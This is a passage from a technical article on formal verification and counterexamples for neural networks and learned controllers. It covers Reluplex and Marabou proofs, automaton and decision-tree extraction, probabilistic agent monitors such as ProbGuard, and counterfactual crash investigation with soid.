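The region covers 3/32 of all possible inputs, or about 9%, and at its corner (1, 0) the output is 1, twice the limit. It also shows that keeping x₂ at 0.25 or above, or x₁ at 0.5 or below, is enough to prevent the failure. The point (0.63, 0.12), where the search happened to stop, shows only that y can exceed the limit by 0.01, which could suggest a marginal error that a slightly looser limit would fix.

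Kaulen and colleagues say that, for larger networks, a tool called NNV can construct and draw the complete set of counterexample inputs. When a network has five inputs and hundreds of units, this set can consist of very many pieces. Readers may then need a summary of it, as with the musician's 4,000-character expression.

### Proving that there is no counterexample

Anyone can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. But if the solver reports that the rule holds, there is no counterexample to check, and the user has to trust the solver or have it produce a proof.

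Suppose the designer of the small network restricts x₂ to at least 0.25. The rule now holds, and the proof is a tree that follows the solver's splits:

- If the first unit is inactive, y is 0 minus something that cannot be negative, so y ≤ 0.
- If the first unit is active and the second inactive, then y = x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Subtracting 2x₂, which is at least 0.5, from x₁ + x₂ gives y ≤ 0.5.
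- If both are active, then y = 1 − 2x₂, which is again at most 0.5.

In the second branch, the proof multiplies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 by 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.25 by 2. A checker needs only these multipliers. It applies them, adds the resulting inequalities and gets y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that y is more than 0.5. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

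In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) adapted the lemma to neural networks and extended the Marabou solver to record the multipliers as it searches. Every split in the search becomes a split in the proof, and every branch ends with its own list of multipliers. A proof can also contain intermediate results. In an example from *PICID* (2025), the solver derives a tighter limit on one variable before it splits a unit, and both branches can then use that limit.

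Certificates have weaknesses too. Some of the certificates that Marabou produced were incorrect, although Isac and colleagues found that the verdicts were right. The certificates also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before Marabou starts recording the proof. The proof can be enormous because its size depends on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of units. The program that checks the proof may have bugs, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in a theorem prover, which also verifies the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on.

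The competition doesn't require proofs yet, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a breach has to supply a counterexample that works. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. A single tool's "holds" verdict without a certificate is therefore weaker evidence than a counterexample that someone has replayed.

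### Making the numbers readable

The ACAS Xu inputs have names and units, so a person can describe a counterexample in a sentence. For example, an invented counterexample with a distance of 20,000, a direction of −2.8, a heading of 0.05 and speeds of 900 and 700 describes an intruder almost four miles away, behind and slightly to the right, flying nearly parallel and more slowly. A pilot could judge whether a strong turn makes sense there. The competition's largest image network has 150,528 inputs, none of which means anything alone. People can look at the whole picture, but one that fools a network may look the same to them as the original.

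One remedy is to look for the counterexample closest to a familiar input. In the small network, the input (0.6, 0.3) gives y = 0.3. The rule holds when each input changes by up to 0.1, but it breaks just beyond (0.7, 0.2). The reader learns how much the inputs can change before the rule breaks, and which direction of change breaks it first. Katz and colleagues measured this kind of margin on ACAS Xu by testing smaller and smaller changes. For one of their five test inputs, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but a change of up to 0.05 could.

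A verified explanation lists the inputs that fix a decision. As long as these keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the result. At (0.6, 0.3), the explanation is "because x₂ is 0.3", since the rule holds for every x₁ when x₂ has that value. Fixing x₁ at 0.6 is not enough, because the rule can still fail, for example if x₂ falls to 0.05.

Finding such explanations takes many calls to a verifier, some of which time out. The usual method adds every undecided input to the explanation, which can make it too long to be useful. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) instead sorts the inputs into three groups: those proven not to matter, those with a known counterexample (a change that alters the decision), and those the verifier could not settle. For a network with about 230,000 ReLU units classifying an image of a handwritten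 digit, the usual explanation covered much of the image. The pixels with a known counterexample covered only a small part and showed how the digit could turn into another one.

Their worked example, a classifier with nine inputs trained on breast cancer data, also shows how much an explanation depends on the method:

| Input | Usual method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | does not matter | does not matter |
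| 6 | counterexample found | counterexample found |
| 7 | timeout, so part of the explanation | unknown |
| 8 | does not matter | counterexample found |
| 9 | timeout, so part of the explanation | counterexample found |

The two methods give different results for input 8, and both are correct, because the new method lets input 7 vary while it tests input 8 and the usual method keeps input 7 fixed. A doctor who reads that input 8 "does not matter" would need to know which other inputs were allowed to change.

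The nearest counterexample may also be harmless. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network is most likely to confuse with "no passing", although confusing it with a 60 km/h sign would be far more dangerous. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous alternative. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that alternative, then finds how many of the top-ranked ones can change by a set amount without making "60" score as high as "stop". The paper reports that ViTaX's explanations scored over 30% better than those of existing methods on fidelity, which measures how well an explanation matches the network's behaviour. The guarantee covers only the comparison between "stop" and "60", so the network could still mistake the stop sign for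 a third sign.

### Every counterexample to a fairness rule

For some kinds of model, a solver can list all the counterexamples. Gisolfi's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), does this for tree ensembles, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each ensemble has ten trees and uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two people who are alike in everything except race and sex form a counterexample if at least six of the ten trees vote differently on them.

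Decision trees divide the inputs into boxes, such as a range of ages combined with a range of working hours, and treat everyone in a box the same. A single counterexample therefore stands for a whole region. After each one, the program adds a formula that excludes the same combination of boxes and searches again, until nothing is left. Some of the counts are:

| Groups compared | Regions that disadvantage the first group | Regions that disadvantage the second |
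| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women and white men | 8,582 | 49 |
| White women and white men | 1,386 | 25 |
| White women and Black men | 1,337 | 106 |
| Black women and white women | 62 | 0 |

The full list shows that women are at a disadvantage almost everywhere, and Black women most of all. A single counterexample could have come from any cell of this table, and a reader who saw only one of the 25 regions in which a white man gets the lower score might have concluded the opposite.

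These counts are of regions, though, and a region can be tiny or contain nobody. Gisolfi checked 40,700 real census records against the known counterexamples for each of ten ensembles and found that between 1 and 303 records per ensemble fell into one. Thousands of regions may therefore affect few actual people. The solver also accepts combinations that are possible but implausible, and the thesis describes a way to restrict the search to plausible ones. A program can also look up each new case in the complete list and warn the user if it falls into a counterexample. Looking up all 40,700 records took about a third of a second.

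### From the solver to the sky

Reluplex works on the network's actual weights, so it doesn't need a surrogate model that could differ from the system. A smaller mismatch remains because most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose the rule for the small network required y to be *below* 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the point (0.7, 0.2) would break the rule, because 0.7 − 0.2 is 0.5. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the result is 0.49999999999999994, so a replay would show no breach.

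The error can also go the other way, so a rule that a solver has proved can fail when the network runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that someone can exploit this by searching for inputs that violate a verifier's guarantee. Reluplex itself rounded, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

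The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed a breach by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the rule's conditions exactly, and a fixed program runs the network on it. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a breach without reaching it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that proved the rule. Ladner and colleagues note that the fixed program rounds too, so another program or processor might give a different result in very close cases. For an aircraft, this test should therefore use the software and hardware that will fly.

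A confirmed counterexample may still describe an encounter that never happens. The rule that failed on 35 networks applies only if the aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound, and the intruder is flying at 60 feet per second (about 41 miles per hour) or less. The solver treats this encounter like any other within the permitted ranges, so somebody who knows the air traffic has to judge how likely it is.

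Some parts of the system are also outside the check. There are networks for 20 and for 40 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, but none for 30, so other software has to choose between them. The rules cover only one advisory at a time, so a bad advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it, and a series of turns that are each sensible could still end in a collision. Katz and colleagues did not check whether following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart, which would also require a model of how both move over time.

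## Learned controllers and agents: checking an extracted model

Reluplex could check the ACAS Xu networks directly because they are small. The language model behind an agent is far larger, and the agent's behavior also depends on its tools and the people it deals with. Engineers can instead check a surrogate model, such as an automaton, a decision tree or a Markov chain.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

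A finite automaton, like the one PolicySummarizer builds from a policy, accepts or rejects a sequence depending on the state it ends in. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns such an automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the system accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton and asks whether it matches the system. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a sequence on which the two differ.

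Suppose a tester wants to learn which sequences of events are possible for a log-in agent that works properly. The agent reads data only while its log-in is valid, and logs in again after the log-in expires. L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence it has tried and a column for each continuation. At first it tries the sequences without any continuation. Doing nothing and logging in are both possible, so L* puts them in the same state. The agent can't read before it has logged in, so the resulting automaton never allows it to read at all. The teacher answers with the counterexample "log in, read", and L* adds "read" as a continuation:

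| Sequence | Possible? | Possible with a read added? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing yet | yes | no |
| log in | yes | yes |
| log in, expiry | yes | no |
| read | no | no |

"Nothing yet" and "log in" now have different rows, so L* gives them separate states. "Nothing yet" and "log in, expiry" still correctly share a state, because the agent behaves the same before its first log-in as after an expiry. The new automaton has three states, one of them for impossible sequences, and it matches the agent.

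In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. A recurrent network reads a sequence symbol by symbol and updates a list of numbers, its internal state, after each one. The tester can answer a membership query by running the network on the sequence, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can compare the network with an automaton on every possible sequence.

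Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's internal states into regions, starting with a single region. They explore both automata in parallel, and when the two disagree about a sequence, they run it through the network to see which is right. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample for L*. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. Every counterexample that L* receives therefore shows a real difference between its automaton and the network. But the search can end with both automata agreeing but wrong.

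The method works well when the network has learned something simple. In one test, Weiss and colleagues trained nine networks to imitate random automata with ten states. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and the other had 155. On average, they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random sequences, even on sequences of 1,000 symbols.

How the teacher looks for counterexamples makes a large difference. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise text with balanced parentheses, and compared their method with a teacher that tries random sequences:

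| | Region method | Random sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the network on its training examples | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Levels of nested parentheses the automaton can follow | 8 | 2 |

An automaton that tracks only two levels of nesting can thus agree with the network 87% of the time. The region method also found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training examples.

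Another network classified email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The search soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction failed. The last automaton before the time limit had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

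L* also requires consistent answers. If a language model sometimes logged in and sometimes didn't in the same situation, the table L* builds would contain contradictions, unless the tester stored the first answer to each query and reused it.

### Copying a controller into a decision tree

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The outcome is a policy, which selects an action for each situation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method that copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree. Each node of the tree asks about one measurement, such as whether the ball is to the left of a certain point, and each leaf names an action. VIPER repeats four steps:

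1. It lets the latest tree control the system and records the situations that arise. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. It looks up what the network would do in each situation.
3. It adds these examples to its collection and draws a sample from it, favouring situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. It trains a new tree on the sample.

At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a situation s in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward the network is expected to collect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. If every action is about equally good, the weight is close to 0, so the tree doesn't need to use nodes to get that situation right.

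This makes the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every round, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. The tree was also faster to check than a neural network for the same game. Finding how much a situation could change before the tree's action changed took just under 3 seconds. With Reluplex, four such checks on the network took between 12 and 649 seconds, and a fifth had not finished after an hour.

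Bastani and colleagues compare the trees and networks by reward, not by how often they choose the same action. Two controllers can each win every round of Pong while moving the paddle quite differently, so equal reward is weak evidence that a proof about the tree also holds for the network.

Later work has criticised the size of the trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller trees can perform as well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

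### Counting what an agent does next

A language-model agent doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, so a model with probabilities suits it better. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs. An expert first chooses true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The program then counts how often one state follows another and converts the counts into probabilities. In a household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on next with a probability of 31/184, or about 17%.

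While the agent runs, a model checker uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent receives a warning and can turn the stove off before leaving.

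Some possible moves never occur in the recorded runs. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. If the agent visited a state 96 times and four moves are possible from there, an unseen move gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(96 + 4), or 1%. That number comes from the formula rather than the agent's recorded behavior, which matters if the rule allows failures in at most 1% of cases.

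A Markov chain also doesn't record how the agent reached its current state. The rule in the household example forbids leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. If the only statements are "stove on" and "agent in the kitchen", absences of one minute and nine minutes are the same state in the chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues handle traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown to each state.

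In household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% compared with an unmonitored agent, but the unmonitored agent completed about a quarter more tasks. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but left more tasks unfinished. The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios, the warning came before the violation. The longest lead time was 15.84 seconds at a setting that produced no false alarms. In one scenario, the lead time was only a hundredth of a second at two of the three thresholds.

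These results show that the warnings are useful, but they don't measure how closely the chain's probabilities match the system's. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that the error stays below a chosen limit if there are enough recorded runs. The number of runs required rises with the square of a factor for how much small errors in the chain can grow. In the driving tests this factor was between 10 million and 100 million, and each chain came from 30 runs, which the researchers acknowledge is far too few for the guarantee.

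### A counterexample that the real system cannot produce

Suppose an engineer builds a surrogate of the log-in agent and uses only one statement to distinguish its states: "the agent has logged in". This merges "login valid" and "login expired" into a single state. The rule is that after an expiry, the agent doesn't read until it has logged in again:

G(expiry → (¬read W login))

The surrogate allows a read from the merged state, because the agent can read while its log-in is valid. It also allows an expiry, which leads back to the same state. The model checker combines the two and returns a violating trace:

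| Step | Event | State in the surrogate | State of the real agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | log in | has logged in | login valid |
| 2 | expiry | has logged in | login expired |
| 3 | read | has logged in | cannot read from here |

To replay the trace, a tester lets the agent log in, waits for the log-in to expire and asks for a customer's record. The agent logs in again before reading the record, so the counterexample is spurious. If a language model controls the agent, the tester should repeat the replay many times.

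The trace also shows the error in the surrogate. The real agent can't read from the state it reaches after step 2, but the surrogate has merged that state with one from which the agent can read. When the engineer splits the merged state in two, allows reading only from "login valid", and runs the check again, the rule holds.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrated with a traffic light, automates this process. It starts with a very coarse model of the system and stops if the model satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it tests whether the real system can produce the counterexample. If so, the method reports the counterexample to the user. If not, it uses the counterexample to choose which states to split, then checks the model again. The final model is often much smaller than the system because the method separates only the states that must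 be distinguished for the proof.

In systems with both choices and probabilities, a counterexample can itself be a small model, which makes it harder to test. Chadha and Viswanathan record which abstract state each state in the counterexample stands for. The counterexample is valid only if the original system can reproduce its behaviour using states that fit this record. Without this requirement, the original system might show similar behaviour in a different part, and the method would wrongly accept the counterexample.

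Bastani and colleagues found a counterexample of this kind in a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network does not have this fault.

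The counterexample shows a real fault in the tree, which Bastani and colleagues extract to run in place of the network. It would be spurious for anyone who planned to run the network itself. They found two ways to repair the fault: adding a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The network still has no such proof, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it has faults of its own.

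### A real breach that the surrogate lacks

A surrogate can also leave out something the system does. Suppose the log-in agent wrongly continues to read records if its log-in expires partway through a long list, but in all the recorded runs the log-in expired between tasks. A surrogate learned from these runs has no read after an expiry, so it satisfies the rule. Replay can't reveal the mistake because there is no counterexample to replay. Someone has to run the agent in new situations and look for behaviour that the surrogate lacks.

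An equivalence query checks whether the surrogate behaves the same as the system. When the query can't be answered exactly, a tester can compare the two on random inputs. If they differ on at least 1% of inputs, the chance that m random inputs reveal no difference is at most 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01m).

L* may need several equivalence queries, and each one could accept a bad automaton. To be 99% confident overall, the tester can allow a 0.5% risk of this for the first query, 0.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1%. The first query requires e^(−0.01m) ≤ 0.005, which gives m ≥ ln(200)/0.01, or about 530 inputs. The second needs about 600.

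If the surrogate and the original system agree on every test input, the tester can be confident that the surrogate is wrong on less than 1% of inputs. But that 1% may include every breach of the rule. A fault that occurs in one session out of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of not appearing in 530 random sessions. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so tests on ordinary customers' requests provide little evidence about requests an attacker picks to cause a failure.

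König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* how rare a real breach can be. They used VIPER to extract 21 trees for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. None of the trees passed a check over 200 steps, and they found actual starting positions that led to a failure for 20 of them. One tree had a nearly perfect average reward and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues proved their own cart-pole tree safe, but only for the first ten steps.

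The check by König and colleagues avoids this problem because its model includes everything the controller can do. The program starts with a box (a range of values for each measurement) that contains every permitted starting position, and splits it wherever the tree's action changes. For each piece, it uses the equations of motion to calculate a new box that is guaranteed to contain every situation that could come next. It rounds all the limits outwards so that rounding errors can't exclude a real possibility.

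If no box reaches an unsafe situation, the controller is safe for the number of steps checked. If one does, the counterexample may be spurious, because a box usually also contains situations that cannot occur.

This approach needs exact equations for the system's surroundings, and none exist for a shop's customers. For a language-model agent, an engineer could instead assume that the agent may call any tool at any time unless ordinary program code prevents it. This model includes every tool call the agent could make, but it satisfies the log-in rule only if the code enforces that rule.

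### When one trace is not enough

Suppose a shop tolerates its agent reading data after its log-in has expired, but in no more than 1% of sessions. A single trace usually can't show that the agent breaks this rule, because the probability of any one trace is rarely above 1%.

Say the log-in expires in 2% of sessions. At each step after that, the agent reads with a probability of 0.3, waits with a probability of 0.5 or logs in again with a probability of 0.2. The most likely violating traces are:

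| After the expiry, the agent | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reads | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% | 0.6% |
| waits, reads | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3% | 0.9% |
| waits twice, reads | 0.02 × 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.15% | 1.05% |

No single trace exceeds 1%, but the three together do, so the set of three is a counterexample. The agent could also wait longer before reading, and all the violating traces together have a probability of 0.02 × 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or exactly 1.2%. If the rule required the probability to be *below* 1.2%, no finite set of traces could show that the rule was broken.

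A sub-model, a part of the chain that breaks the rule by itself, avoids this difficulty. Here it needs only three states (start, expired and the forbidden read) and the waiting loop. It accounts for the full 1.2% and shows that the traces have a common cause.

The most likely traces can also draw attention to the wrong part of a model. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives an example of a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 0.5 but always fails. It takes a left branch with a probability of 0.4 and a right branch with a probability of 0.6. The right branch contains a loop that usually repeats many times, so its probability is spread over many traces, each below 1%. The six most likely traces all take the left branch. An engineer who repaired that branch completely would still have a system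 that fails 60% of the time. The paper's method avoids this by grouping similar traces and adding up their probabilities.

Sub-models can also become too large to read. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, instead look for the smallest set of commands in the model's source code that is enough to break the rule. For the log-in agent, one of these would be the command that sets the three probabilities after an expiry. To repair the model, an engineer has to change at least one of the listed commands, and can read them as they appear in the source code. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, but Wimmer and colleagues found it for several standard examples.

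### Training on sub-models

A controller can also practise in a sub-model that breaks a rule. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses such sub-models to reduce accidents during training.

Their controller explores an unfamiliar environment and learns which situations are unsafe by getting into them. Meanwhile, a program condenses what the controller has encountered into a small model. In one environment, this reduced 3,200 states to 30. If accidents become too frequent, exploration stops and the program extracts several small sub-models in which the controller is likely to have an accident. The controller then trains in simulations of these sub-models and is penalised for each accident, so it becomes less likely to repeat the same actions in the real environment.

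The simulations use only moves that the controller has made. If the sub-model contains a move with no recorded example, the program discards the simulation. This removes some spurious counterexamples, but it may also remove real ones that include moves the controller has not yet made.

Ji and Filieri compared the safety rate during exploration with that of standard training:

| Environment | Standard training | With sub-models |
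| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Grid with continuous positions | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% |

The average relative increase in the safety rate was 40.3%, which they incorrectly report as the average reduction in safety violations. If the safety rate is the share of attempts without a violation, violations fell by about 29% on average. Compared with standard training, the reward was slightly higher in three of the environments and lower for the Mars rover.

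### Learning a controller and checking it before use

A surrogate can itself be the controller that will run, rather than a stand-in for it. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in CPLUS, a method for controllers that can't fully observe their surroundings. CPLUS adapts L* by using a planning program to answer questions about single situations and a model checker in place of the equivalence query.

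In one example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide. It can see the colour of its cell but not its position. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Under the rule, the robot must avoid dangerous cells and stay on the grid forever with probability above 0.7.

CPLUS first asks the planner what to do at the start. The planner answers "go right", and the first controller generalises this to always going right. The model checker returns a trace in which the robot moves right four times and leaves the grid. This trace has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The rule requires the probability of failure to be below 0.3, so this one trace is enough to show that the controller breaks it.

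CPLUS then compares the trace with the planner's advice and finds that after three moves right, the planner would go up. It adds this difference to its table and builds a new controller that goes right three times and then moves up and down between safe cells. The robot reaches those cells with probability at least 0.9³, or 0.729, so the new controller passes.

The planner chooses its actions by sampling and can be wrong, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because the model checker examines the finished controller. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast this with black-box checking, which learns a model of an existing system and checks that model. If the check succeeds, the tester still has to establish that the model matches the system. With CPLUS, the only remaining question is whether the description of the robot's surroundings is accurate.

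No method can solve every problem of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable. CPLUS is guaranteed to succeed if the planner's own behaviour is safe enough and needs only a limited memory. In one test, a robot had to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 internal states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none within ten minutes. On five random 20 × 20 grids with a required safety of 50%, CPLUS found no controllers and PAYNT found four. CPLUS also slows down when the robot can make many different observations.

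VESPA starts with a finished decision tree and uses counterexamples to retrain it. When a cart-pole controller fails the check, the counterexample is a box of situations in which the pole has tilted too far or the cart has left its track. Training from there would be pointless because it is too late to prevent the failure. The program therefore records the controller's actions and works backwards through the equations of motion, ten steps for cart-pole, to an earlier box of situations where a different action could still help. Half of the new training runs start there, and the rest from the usual positions. The program then checks the retrained tree.

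An engineer would also learn more from the earlier box. It gives ranges for four familiar quantities (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn) at a moment when the controller could still have acted differently.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same process without the counterexamples, in which every training run started from the usual positions:

| | Before retraining | Without counterexamples | VESPA |
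| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Mountain car: runs ending with a fully proved controller | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

In the mountain car task, a car has to swing back and forth to escape a valley within 200 steps. Most of the improvement in both tasks came from further training and repeated checks, but the counterexamples sped it up. On cart-pole, VESPA reached in two rounds what the other process reached in ten. The cart-pole figures are minimums because many checks ran out of memory, and no controller was proved safe for all 200 steps.

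Spurious counterexamples were rare for the mountain car. König and colleagues ran the controllers from 2,737 small starting regions where the check had found no proof, and 98.6% of them contained a real failure. Spurious behaviour affected the cart-pole results more. When the researchers split the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and checked each separately, the proof extended further in 16 of 21 cases.

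The safer cart-pole controllers also earned less reward, averaging 423 out of a possible 500, down from 496. König and colleagues think this is because the new training runs ended after 200 steps, while the reward counts how long the pole stays up out of 500 steps.

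## A driving decision examined after a crash

VESPA looks for failures before anyone relies on a controller. After a crash, investigators already know about the failure and want to find out why the program acted as it did. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, CLEAR, and a tool, soid, that let an investigator question a decision program much as a lawyer questions a witness.

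Their main example is a simulated crash at an intersection. A red car approaches with the right of way and its right turn signal on. A blue self-driving car enters the intersection, but the red car goes straight on and the two collide. The blue car is at fault because it didn't have the right of way. How serious the fault is depends on why it moved, and the log fits three explanations:

- A standard car drove with ordinary care and relied on the signal.
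- An impatient car would have gone whatever the red car signalled.
- A pathological car looks for opportunities to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud.

The law usually punishes intentional harm most severely. Judson and colleagues point out that this one decision could have the same explanation in both the standard and the pathological car: a crash seemed unlikely, so moving on served the car's goal. To tell the cars apart, an investigator has to know what each would have done in other situations.

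### Asking what would have happened

A factual query is about what the program did in the situation recorded in the log. A counterfactual query is about what it would do in a different situation, and can cover a whole family of situations. A "would" query checks whether the program acts in a certain way in all of them, and a "might" query checks whether it does so in at least one.

The log describes the moment before the crash as a list of values:

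agent1_pos_x = 1.376 ∧ … ∧ agent1_signal_choice = 2

Here agent1 is the red car and 2 stands for its right turn signal. Suppose the investigator suspects that the blue car would have moved whatever the red car signalled. In logic, the claim is:

(φ* ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → move = 1

The formula φ* describes the logged situation but lets the signal be 0, 1 or 2. F is the situation exactly as logged, and ¬F excludes it so that the answer concerns only the alternatives. Π describes how the program decides. The solver either proves the claim or returns a counterexample, which here is a signal value that would have kept the car from moving.

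### Turning the program into formulas

Symbolic execution produces Π by running the program with symbols in place of some of the inputs. Whenever the program branches, a solver checks which branches are possible, and the execution follows each of them. Every path through the program then becomes a formula.

Suppose a very simple program moves the car if the other car signals right, and otherwise only if the other car is more than 10 metres away. It has three paths:

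| Signal | Distance | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | any | move = 1 |
| not right | more than 10 m | move = 1 |
| not right | 10 m or less | move = 0 |

Π joins the three rows with "or". If the log shows a right turn signal at 6 metres and the query changes only the signal, only the last row fits. The solver might return "signal = none, move = 0", which refutes the claim that the car would have moved anyway.

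For programs written in C, soid uses the symbolic execution engine KLEE-Float and the solver Z3. The engine receives the query's conditions before it starts, so it only follows paths that are possible under those conditions. This makes the task much smaller than verifying the program for every input.

### Letting each answer shape the next question

In the CLEAR loop, the investigator picks a moment from the log, changes some conditions and names a behaviour, such as moving. The tool returns a proof or a concrete situation, and the answer joins a list of established facts. The investigator then chooses another question or stops. The name alludes to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which runs automatically. CLEAR needs a person because nobody has a formal rule that separates an honest mistake from reckless driving.

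Judson and colleagues describe a second crash, which they did not run through the tool, to show how the questions build on each other. A truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car. A smart intersection mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late for the car to stop. The investigator first asks whether the warning made the car brake, then whether a correct warning would have made it brake, or brake harder. If both answers are yes, the intersection system bears much of the blame. If both are no, the warning had little influence and the fault lies with the car.

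### Three cars in the same crash

To test soid, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the blue car in a driving simulator, Gym-Duckietown. All three used the same C code, but each had its own decision model. They trained the models with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The standard car lost a large reward for crashing. The impatient car earned 2,000 points for completing its route and lost nothing for a collision. The pathological car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its route.

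The table shows the answers and the average times over ten runs:

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the car decide to move? | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 4.2 s |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal were different? | yes | no | no | 3 | 7.7–7.8 s |
| The same, with a third car outside the intersection | yes | no | no | 3 | 16.3–16.7 s |
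| Might it have stayed still if the signal and the red car's position could vary? | yes | no | yes | 19 | 139–280 s |

The signal distinguishes the standard car from the other two, and the position distinguishes the impatient car from the pathological one. The third car did not affect the decision or add any paths, but it doubled the time. Letting the position vary took 18 to 36 times as long as varying only the signal.

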